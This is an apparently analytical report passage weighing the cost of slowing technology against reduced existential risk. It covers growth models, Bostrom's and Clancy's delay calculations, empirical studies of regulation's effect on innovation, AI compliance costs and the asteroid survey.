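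Their more general comparison has a weakness: it assumes that governments already divide their money sensibly among dangers, judged by the interests of people now alive, so that an extra dollar does equal short-term good wherever it goes. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments neglect catastrophes. If they are right, there are still cheap ways to reduce the risk, and money spent on preventing extinction could do much more good than Alexandrie and Eden's ratio implies.

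Alexandrie and Eden also estimate that, because the universe is expanding, each year's delay in settling space puts about two ten-billionths of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a one-year standstill lowers the chance of survival by about 6.5 in 10,000, a loss about three million times as large. For someone who cares only about how many people eventually live, almost all the harm from a delay therefore comes from the added danger rather than the lost growth.

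### Whether rich societies are buying safety

In the growth models, wealth makes the world safer because people with more to lose pay more for protection. Gilson reports Jones's view that society should spend far more on AI safety than it does now. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving says AI safety receives much less philanthropic money than work against climate change, which got about $9–15 billion in 2023. But low spending is a government failure only if good measures are available at a low price, as Shulman and Thornley believe they are. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, even an ideal planner spends nothing today, because the first precautions achieve too little.

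People may also value protection less than the wage figures imply. Gans reports in *I think we will be ok* that the economist Judith Chevalier calculated, from spending on asteroid defence, that societies value a life at only about $750,000. At that value, Shulman and Thornley's programme is worth about $69 billion under their cautious assumptions and fails the test. Under their preferred assumptions it is worth about $510 billion and still passes. But asteroid spending is a poor guide to what people want, because no single buyer has much reason to pay for protection that benefits everyone. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending, although she accepts his main conclusion that society should invest significantly.

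If governments are neglecting good measures, the policy response that the growth models rely on is largely missing. That neglect also makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition easy to meet, because a government could buy a lot of safety with measures that hardly affect progress. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs at most $40 billion a year, or about 0.13 percent of US GDP, and part of that money pays for new vaccines and detection technology. But spending a tenth of GDP would probably draw many scientists and engineers away from other work. Jones's model leaves this out, because income in the model grows at the same rate however much people spend on safety.

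For AI, it is less clear that money can buy protection without slowing progress. Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI improvement dramatically. If he is right, the main loss is technological progress, which a calculation that counts only spending on safety leaves out. Shulman and Thornley would instead pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to such research reduced the danger without any delay, but only because he assumed that the research was productive.

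### What a dollar of safety buys

Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes, so the published figures are assumptions, and they differ widely. Under Jones's baseline formula, spending $400 billion lowers extinction risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same sum lowers the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, about 22 times as much, and their preferred figure is five times larger still. Both assumptions could be right, because extinction and global catastrophe are different risks.

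Shulman and Thornley defend their figure with a thought experiment. They imagine a large number of possible worlds that fit the available evidence about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar. The fraction is small, but a programme can cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still prevent a catastrophe in fewer worlds than that.

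A smaller programme needs a smaller reduction in risk to justify its cost. At $10 million a life, $10 billion spent on AI safety over a decade would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 3 in a million. The money would still have to make AI safer, and people in the field disagree about which work does. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than a thousand) notes that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of having increased it. Jones's formula excludes that possibility because it only allows risk to fall as spending rises.

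## Estimates of what slower science and later AI would cost

When a safety measure delays technology, people go without the income, medicine and longer lives that the technology would have brought. The size of that loss depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom's estimate for everyone who might ever live can justify delays of millions of years, but his estimate for people alive today often justifies no delay at all.

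### When every future life counts

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives are lost by delaying space settlement. Most of the energy of stars goes unused, and an advanced civilization could use it to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could support 10^23 at a time. Each century of delay in settling it would therefore lose about 10^23 lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If the people were simulated minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

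Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses a small fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the stars stay usable for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years then loses 1 percent of the future's value, which is as much as humanity would gain by cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Bostrom estimates that such a cut is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, reducing the risk by one in a million is worth a delay of 1,000 years.

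The calculation counts only the time lost to a delay, not any change in existential risk. By Bostrom's trade-off between delay and risk, the small drop in the probability of survival from a one-year standstill in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation is as bad as 650,000 years of delay that leaves the risk unchanged.

Discounting greatly shortens the delay that a cut in risk can justify. Utilitarians usually reject the idea that a person's welfare matters less because it comes later, and Bostrom thinks his conclusion could hold under some discounting. But it does not hold at the constant yearly rates that economists commonly use. At 2 percent a year, postponing the whole future by one year reduces its value by 2 percent. If survival is otherwise nearly certain, cutting existential risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about six months, instead of 10 million years.

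Bostrom's conclusion also weakens for anyone who holds a person-affecting view, on which it harms no one if future people never come to exist. On that view, extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each person alive, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. If some of those people could live long enough to benefit from far more advanced technology, faster progress would save lives. Bostrom returned to that possibility in 2026.

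### A one-year pause in science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy examines whether making science more productive does good if science also enables more people to engineer deadly viruses. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

Clancy compares two worlds that are identical except that science stops for a year in one of them. After the pause, people in that world are always a year behind, so they are a little poorer and less healthy than they would have been. But the discoveries that let small groups build new pathogens also come a year late. He calls the more dangerous period after those discoveries the "time of perils", a phrase he uses only for biological dangers.

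To add health to income, he measures both in a common unit, the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his preferred model, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, he puts spending on science at about $360 billion a year, so a year of science is worth roughly $25 trillion. If that average return applies to small changes too, a safety rule that slowed science by 1 percent for one year would cost about $250 billion, more than six times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's whole programme.

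Clancy estimates the danger using a tournament in which subject experts debated existential risks with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 10.25 percent. Clancy converts forecasts like these into yearly rates, which for 2030 to 2050, for example, are about 0.06 percent for superforecasters and 0.36 percent for experts.

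He first leaves out the possibility that civilization ends. Science is then worth having as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15 percent of people a year, or 12 million at today's population. The forecasts are far below that limit. If these pandemics happen as often as the superforecasters predict, expected deaths would stay below it even if each one killed everyone. If they happen as often as the experts predict, the average pandemic would have to kill more than 40 percent of humanity to reach it.

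Including extinction risk can change whether faster science seems worthwhile. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' forecasts make faster science undesirable if the future is worth more than 100 years of today's welfare. Multiplying that threshold by 140 gives around 14,000 years for the superforecasters, ignoring the two groups' smaller disagreement about ordinary deaths.

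For someone who counts only people now alive, the future is worth about 40 years of today's welfare, so faster science is better under either set of forecasts. If the future is worth a thousand years, the answer depends on which forecasts one believes. If it is worth a million years, slower science is better even on the superforecasters' numbers. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but says that evidence is lacking on what the long-run future is worth and on how harmful technologies not yet invented will be.

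The result also depends on whether pausing science removes a year of danger. If scientific progress both starts and eventually ends the time of perils, a pause delays both dates and the dangerous period lasts just as long. If the period has already begun, a pause delays only its end and so prolongs it. But Clancy suggests that advanced AI might develop defences against engineered pathogens independently of academic science. A short delay in biology could then prevent the danger altogether, because the defences would be ready first. He leaves out the risks of AI itself, partly because companies outside the academic system drive its progress, so his estimates are of little use for judging a pause in AI.

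A targeted measure would avoid most of the cost of a general pause, if people could separate dangerous research from the rest. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that the sciences were too intertwined for this, and that any attempt to keep useful and harmful subjects apart would probably break down within a decade. Clancy answers that even several years of separation could be valuable if AI is about to transform society. Von Neumann's argument is therefore weaker against measures that only need to work for a few years.

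### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In the simplest version of his model, as Markus Academy (2023) summarizes it from a talk he gave, a planner chooses how intensively to use AI to maximize the product of the probability of survival and the utility of consumption. The intensity of use can be thought of as a number of years.

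In one model, each year of AI use makes people 10 percent richer and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. According to a popular account of the model, The Digital Speaker's *AI*, people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in exchange for a fifty-fold rise in income over 40 years.

That result requires logarithmic utility (γ = 1), under which every doubling of income is worth the same amount. It also assumes that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, which sets today's utility at 6. Each year of AI adds 0.1 to utility and puts 1 percent of all utility at risk. At the start, that 1 percent is only 0.06, less than the gain, so the planner continues. After 40 years, utility has reached 10 and 1 percent of it equals the yearly gain, so the planner stops. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent.

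When γ is higher, extra income soon becomes less useful to people, but staying alive remains valuable. On the same assumptions, the planner stops after 4.5 years if γ is 2, accepting a total risk of about 4 percent, and after 2.4 years if γ is 3, accepting about 2 percent.

The answer changes again if AI also helps people live longer. The table gives the largest risk worth taking in a single gamble that either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. In this example, people discount the future at 1 percent a year, and 1 percent of them die each year unless AI halves that rate. These figures are calculated from round numbers and are not results that Jones published.

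| γ | AI raises growth only | AI raises growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% |

When γ is 3, no amount of wealth can raise the utility of a year above 6.5, compared with 6 today, so even unlimited wealth would justify only a small risk of extinction. Halving mortality would lengthen the average life, after discounting, from 50 years to about 67. A 75 percent chance of living 67 years gives an expected 50 years, so halving mortality would offset a 25 percent risk of extinction even without economic growth. γ matters much less in this case because the benefit of longer life and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life.

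*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarizes Jones's paper with the same two findings: the best length of time to use AI is very sensitive to γ, and lower mortality greatly increases the risk worth taking. How much people would lose from a delay to AI thus depends less on how much growth AI would bring than on whether it would lower mortality, and nobody knows whether it would halve it.

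In this simple model, stopping AI is safe, and nobody can use a pause to make AI less dangerous. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include economic growth from other sources and safety research during a pause. In August 2025 he reported that his code had sometimes chosen an option that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

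### Counting the people who die while waiting

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom measures the harm of delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by the deaths of people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

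He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If everyone instead had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect about 1,400. Launching superintelligence at once then gives people more expected years than never launching it, as long as the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

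Few people propose never building it, so the comparison that matters more is between launching now and launching later. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. Waiting pays until the risk has fallen to

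(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With the death rates that match 40 and 1,400 years, this is 69 percent if safety work removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, 19 percent if it removes 10 percent, and 3 percent if it removes half. The faster safety improves, the less risk is worth taking now, because a short wait would remove so much of it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

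| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety work achieves nothing, people die because of the delay and the risk doesn't fall. If it works very quickly, a wait of a year or two is enough.

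Discounting makes Bostrom's planner more willing to delay the launch, because most of the added years of life lie centuries away. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years of life after a successful launch are worth about 33 years, and the 40 years without one are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch, compared with never launching, drops from 97 to 44 percent. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, it would rise to 72 percent. Discounting had the opposite effect in the calculation about all future lives, where it increased the loss from delay.

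Bostrom also considers when a pause should come. He expects safety research to be most productive after a lab has built a system capable of superintelligence but before the lab releases it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, safety work during this period cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the following year and 5 percent for the next five years. With an initial risk of 5 percent, the best pause lasts 3.6 months. With 20 or 50 percent, it lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate falls to 5 percent, and with 80 percent it lasts 6.3 years.

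For a system that would normally be five years away and would carry a 20 percent risk if launched today, he would skip the five years if he could and then pause for 1.3 years. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In Gan's model, the best time to pause is much earlier, because he assumes that lessons from weak systems also protect against stronger ones.

The short waits in the table depend partly on an unrealistic death rate. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, starting immediately. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so a delay of a few years would cause far fewer deaths than his model implies. With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety work that removes 10 percent of it a year,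 putting the actual death rate into his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The correct wait is somewhat shorter, since today's population will age in the meantime, but it is still several years.

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers mostly objected to whose interests the paper counts. One pointed out that a count of life-years misses ordinary people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences, but said he was working out one part of a larger moral view and would not endorse that part as the whole. He added that governments care more about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. They do, but they may still give the distant future some weight, and with so many possible lives at stake, even a small weight could reverse the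 result.

Other readers said Bostrom had left out important outcomes. Medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, and he accepts that this would justify a longer wait. A few powerful people might use AI to dominate everyone else permanently, which could be worse than death for those they ruled. His formula omits this outcome, and including it would make an early launch less attractive.

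Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, move the work into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Computer hardware might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. The table of waiting times includes none of these costs of a badly designed pause.

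### Which assumptions decide the verdict

The four calculations rest on very different assumptions about the world without the new technology. Bostrom's 2003 essay counts a delay only as lost time. In Clancy's model, the new biological dangers begin only once science has advanced far enough. In Jones's model, a society that stops using AI faces no extinction risk, though its members still die of ordinary causes. In Bostrom's 2026 paper, nearly everyone now alive dies in a world without superintelligence.

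*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) analyzes the same trade-off as Bostrom's timing model, but for the survival of humanity instead of individuals. According to Bostrom, Binder's planner waits until the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. To show how much the values and the background danger matter, the next table applies both models to the same launch, which has an initial risk of 20 percent that safety work reduces by 10 percent a year.

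| What counts | Danger while waiting | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 2.5% die each year | 8 months |
| The same, with today's actual death rate | 0.8% die each year | about 11 years |
| The same as the first row, discounted at 3% a year | 2.5% die each year | 2.6 years |
| Also discounted, and life after launch is twice as good | 2.5% die each year | none |
| Humanity's survival | 1% chance of extinction each year | 8 years |
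| Humanity's survival | 0.1% chance of extinction each year | 29 years |
| Humanity's survival | none | no end |

The first, third and fourth waits come from Bostrom. The others were calculated from the two models. The rows on survival assume that a successful launch ends all danger of extinction.

Under the same assumptions about AI, the justified wait grows from months to decades when the goal changes from saving people now alive to ensuring humanity's survival. Individuals die far more often than civilizations, so someone who counts individual deaths will see much more harm in waiting. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and still disagree about whether to pause.

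The danger of going without the technology matters just as much to someone who cares only about survival. If waiting were perfectly safe, they could wait forever while the risk of launching kept falling. If waiting carried a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, they should launch after eight years, when the risk of launching has fallen to just under 9 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish actors would accept more risk than that, so giving them better safety techniques might lead them to launch sooner and would not always make the world safer.

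Only the last three rows bear on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. That argument concerns survival alone, so Clancy's $25 trillion and the daily death toll count against a delay only if they also affect the risk of extinction. If the delay also stopped safety research, the best wait would be zero in every row with a background danger.

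## Statistical studies of how rules affect innovation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model assumes that technology advances at the same rate however strictly a government regulates its use. Economists have tested that assumption on rules about workplaces, personal data and fuel. Their studies show how much a rule can reduce innovation and what kind of innovation is lost, although none of these rules was meant to prevent an existential catastrophe.

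Countries with strict rules differ from other countries in many ways, so comparing national averages shows little about the effects of those rules. The better studies use a rule that affects some firms but not other, similar firms, or that affects some firms more than others.

### A French rule that starts at 50 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. This gives a firm with 49 employees a reason not to grow, and so not to invent things that would make it grow. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen looked for this effect in the tax and patent records of about 182,000 firms from 1994 to 2007.

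The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees and then rises more slowly. Since something other than the rule might explain that pattern, the study also examined how exporters' patenting changed when foreign demand for their products grew. It measured demand by what each foreign market imported from countries other than France, so a French firm's own success could not affect the figure. On average, a 10 percent larger market led to about 1.1 percent more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded far less, and the estimated effect on them was negative.

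To estimate the loss for France as a whole, Aghion and colleagues treat the rule as a tax on profit, τ, that firms pay once they pass the threshold. In their model, the slope of innovation against firm size above 50 employees, divided by the slope below it, equals

(1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)),

where η describes how steeply the cost of research rises as a firm does more of it. They take η to be 1.5, which makes the exponent 2. The ratio in the data is 0.949, so τ is 1 − √0.949, or about 2.6 percent. A tax of that size lowers total innovation by 5.7 percent and annual growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

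| Assumption | Loss of innovation |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.7% |
| Research cost rises less steeply (η = 1.3) | 9.2% |
| Research cost rises more steeply (η = 2) | 2.9% |
| Implicit tax at the 25th percentile of its estimated range | 1.0% |
| Implicit tax at the 75th percentile | 10.5% |
| Exporting manufacturers only | 14–15% |

The national figure is much less certain than the effect near the threshold. The two slopes are 1.80 and 1.71, and the gap of 0.09 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.11. The range in the table comes from redrawing both slopes at random within their margins of error. In roughly one draw in five, the slope is steeper above the threshold than below, which would mean that the rule does not reduce innovation.

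The rule also seems to have had little effect on the most important inventions. Aghion and colleagues find hardly any dip below 50 employees among the 10 percent of patents that later inventors cited most. A breakthrough that makes a firm much larger is worth the extra duties, while a small improvement that takes it from 49 to 51 employees isn't. When they allow for both kinds of invention, the national loss falls only slightly, to 5.3 percent, because there are many small improvements and they still add to growth.

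Other labour rules have had different effects. The French study cites one study of US states in which protection against dismissal increased innovation, and another of multinational firms in which strict employment protection reduced radical inventions but not incremental ones, the reverse of the French result. The 5.7 percent estimate therefore applies to one set of duties with an unusually sharp threshold, and economists have no general figure for how much regulation reduces innovation. The estimate also leaves out any benefits of the rule, such as greater trust between employers and staff.

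### Europe's data rules and the missing apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how firms use the personal data of people in the European Union. Many app developers earn money from advertising that relies on such data, so the law threatened their revenue and added paperwork. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47 percent.

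The apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of use, and few people would have missed them. The apps that never appeared are a more serious loss. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. The use of each quarter's new apps, relative to the number of Android users, fell by 45 percent, almost as much as the number of new apps, which fell by 47 percent. Use would have fallen much less if developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, because the law would then mainly have discouraged failures. Janßen and colleagues conclude that success was close to unpredictable. They estimate that users would eventually lose 32 percent of the value they get from apps, once the store contained only apps from the smaller post-GDPR cohorts. This loss is smaller than the fall in new apps because people can partly replace a missing app with another.

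If the result is right, a safety rule that closes existing projects may harm innovation much less than one that discourages new attempts, even when the projects look equally unpromising. Regulators can see which existing products people use but can't tell which unbuilt ones would have succeeded.

However, the study has no proper comparison group, because the GDPR applies to any firm that handles EU residents' data, wherever the firm is based. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 38 to 50 percent of apps from six other places, including Japan and India. Either the law affected developers everywhere or some other cause did.

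Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argue for the second explanation. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time. More than 116,000 disappeared in a single day, well before the GDPR took effect, and the number of apps in Apple's store, where the same law applied, did not fall similarly. Janßen and colleagues anticipate part of this argument and point out that apps asking for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that asked for none. But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so that pattern fits both explanations. The law probably caused far fewer exits than the headline figure suggests.

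The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because new apps on Apple's store had also fallen by about half by late 2018. A worldwide slump in app development could still explain part of it. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. That suggests a real effect, though perhaps not one large enough to halve the number of new apps. The survey missed anyone who had given up developing apps.

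The law's benefit for privacy looks modest in the same data. The usage-weighted share of apps that asked for sensitive permissions fell from 75 to 71 percent, and it had already been falling. Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on privacy, so their results don't show whether the law's benefits outweighed its harms.

### Fuel taxes and the direction of research

The French rule and the GDPR made many kinds of innovation less profitable. A fuel tax makes research on petrol engines less profitable but research on electric cars more profitable. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied how carmakers respond in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They counted valuable patents, which they defined as those taken out in Europe, Japan and the United States. They classed patents for internal combustion engines as "dirty" and those for electric, hybrid and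 hydrogen vehicles as "clean".

Fuel taxes change at different times in different countries, and carmakers depend on different markets. A tax rise in Japan, for example, matters more to Toyota than to General Motors. The study could therefore give each firm its own fuel price and compare firms that faced different prices in the same year. It weighted each country's price by the firm's patents there before the study period and by the size of the country's economy (Hémous, 2024, *Green Innovation*, a lecture by one of the study's co-authors). Because the weights were fixed in advance, a firm could not change them by moving into markets that suited its research.

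Firms that faced higher fuel prices produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Hémous gives an elasticity of about −0.8 for engine patents that don't improve fuel efficiency, so a 10 percent higher fuel price is associated with about 8 percent fewer of them. The number of patents for making petrol engines more efficient barely changed. Higher fuel prices make saving fuel more valuable but also shrink the market for petrol cars, and the two effects roughly cancel.

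A firm's past also affects what it invents. Aghion and colleagues find that carmakers tend to keep patenting the kind of technology, dirty or clean, in which they already have experience. Their inventors also respond to what other firms in the same country are working on. A field should therefore be easier to redirect while it is young, and a temporary measure may have lasting effects, because firms that have learned to make clean cars keep improving them. This gives some support to the case for differential technological development.

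These results concern the direction of research more than its total amount. A carmaker that hires battery engineers may take them from another industry, and a count of car patents would not show that industry's loss. Redirection also depends on having a substitute, which carmakers had because an electric car does much the same job as a petrol car. In some other models that Aghion and colleagues discuss, innovation can improve either energy use or other inputs that firms need alongside energy. Higher energy prices then shift effort towards saving energy but may also reduce total innovation, so even energy-saving research may not grow. Tools for engineering pathogens may be closer to this case if they are also needed to develop vaccines.

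A fuel tax also leaves every firm free to continue dirty research if it accepts lower profits. A reduction of 8 percent is useful for pollution, but it might achieve very little for a technology that could cause an existential catastrophe in the hands of a single developer.

### What nuclear caution cost

Nuclear power shows how hard it is to say what a safety rule has cost. American reactors became much more expensive to build from the 1970s onward, and critics often blame regulators. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) divides the increase among its causes. Costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, built to hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than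 doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that increase. Construction workers were also far less productive than the industry had expected.

This breakdown may still understate the role of regulation. If a regulator changes a requirement halfway through construction, much of the added cost shows up as idle labor and extra supervision. However, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* that costs rose much more slowly in many other countries and fell in some. Those countries also regulated their reactors, so safety rules do not have to make construction as expensive as it became in the United States. Repeating a standard design and keeping the rules stable during construction may matter more.

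Japan provides a clearer estimate of the effects of shutting down existing reactors. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and burned more fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by different amounts in different regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, used those differences to estimate how higher prices affected deaths. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather.

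*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a research brief on an earlier version of the work, compares these deaths with the toll of the accident. Radiation is projected to eventually kill about 130 people, and the evacuation killed an estimated 1,232. If the estimates of deaths from higher electricity prices hold for the whole country, those prices killed more people within four years than the accident and evacuation combined.

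That comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing the reactors could save lives only by preventing later accidents. The shutdown caused an estimated toll of more than 1,362 deaths in four years, so it would have saved lives overall only if Japan's reactors would otherwise have had an accident as deadly as Fukushima at least once every four years. That seems very unlikely, and the calculation leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. The case against the shutdown is therefore probably stronger than the comparison suggests, provided the estimate from the study's sample can be extended to all of Japan.

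The evidence from nuclear power is weak evidence about existential risk. Even a terrible reactor accident has a limited toll, which one can weigh against deaths from cold. An existential catastrophe has no comparable limit, so preventing one could be worth many such side effects. Most of the harm in Japan also came from giving up an existing technology rather than losing new technology. The rise in American construction costs is closer to a loss of technological progress, because an industry that builds few reactors has little chance to improve them.

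### Compliance costs for AI developers

The available figures for AI laws are mostly forecasts. In its 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The total is 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, objected that the think tank had applied the maximum overhead of 17 percent far too widely. That maximum was meant for firms that did not yet meet any of the requirements.

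Both estimates concern uses of AI such as software for screening job applicants. They predate the duties that legislators added for general-purpose models, and they have little bearing on companies that train the world's most capable systems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the states' legislatures passed in 2025, mainly require such large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

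Suppose a developer hires 50 people to comply with both laws, at $400,000 each a year, for a total of $20 million a year. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The compliance staff would cost about 2 percent as much as one such run. Even if the true cost of compliance were several times higher, it would hardly change how much computing power a leading developer could afford.

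A compulsory wait could matter far more than the money spent on compliance. Suppose a developer finishes a stronger model every six months, and a law makes it wait another month while outsiders test each one. If the developer cannot start on the next model until the tests are over, every cycle takes seven months and progress slows by about 14 percent. If it can train the next model during the tests, the law hardly slows progress at all. An estimate of staff costs would be the same in both cases.

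### From firms to the world's rate of progress

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition concerns broad technological progress across the world, which none of these studies measures. How much danger the French rule would have to remove to break even in the growth model depends on how much of the world's research it covers. If every country adopted the rule and permanently lost 5.7 percent of its innovation, the rule would have to remove 5.7 percent of the danger. If only France had it, and France did 3 percent of the world's research, the world would lose about 0.17 percent of its innovation, and the rule would have to remove only about 0.17 percent of the danger.

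Comparing firms that a rule affects with firms that it spares can overstate or understate how much innovation the rule prevents. If the spared firms take over projects that the affected firms drop, the comparison overstates the loss, because the world still gets the inventions. But the spared firms may also rely on discoveries that the affected firms no longer make. Innovation then slows in both groups, and the comparison misses part of the loss.

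The second error is likely to be larger for a field whose results many others use. Halving the number of new games in the Play Store would affect few laboratories, but a rule that slowed AI by half could delay work in medicine, materials and pathogen detection if researchers in those fields relied on AI.

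## Case histories of safeguards and halts

Governments and companies have taken a few measures specifically to prevent a global or near-global catastrophe: a search for large asteroids, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, American limits on research with dangerous pathogens, and the pauses AI companies announced in 2026. These cases show how precisely a measure can target a danger and how much progress it delays. They are much weaker evidence of how far the risk fell, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen.

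### The search for large asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre across would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world if it hit the Earth. In 1994 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, every asteroid of this size that crosses the Earth's orbit, according to the audit text in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG Report*. NASA opened an office for the search in 1998, with the goal of finding 90 percent of them. Astronomers had found 93 percent by 2011, according to ECN's *NASA catalogs thousands of asteroids near Earth* (2011), and 95 percent by 2014, according to Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014). Astronomers can estimate the total from how often a new search turns up objects already in the catalogue.

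The search was cheap. *NASA asteroid defense program falls short* (2014) puts its budget at $40 million a year by 2014, but Physics Today notes that funding had grown tenfold in five years. The programme therefore ran on around $4 million a year for most of the time astronomers were finding the large asteroids. Finding them probably cost less than $100 million, excluding space telescopes. The search also did not prohibit anything. The world spends about $3 trillion a year on research, so even if the full $100 million had come out of other science, the loss would equal about 18 minutes of the world's research.

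In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates that the chance of an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across hitting the Earth in an average century is about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers have found 95 percent of these asteroids, and none of those poses a real threat in the next hundred years. The remaining danger comes from the undiscovered 5 percent, so Ord's estimate for the next century is a twentieth of the average, or 1 in 120,000.

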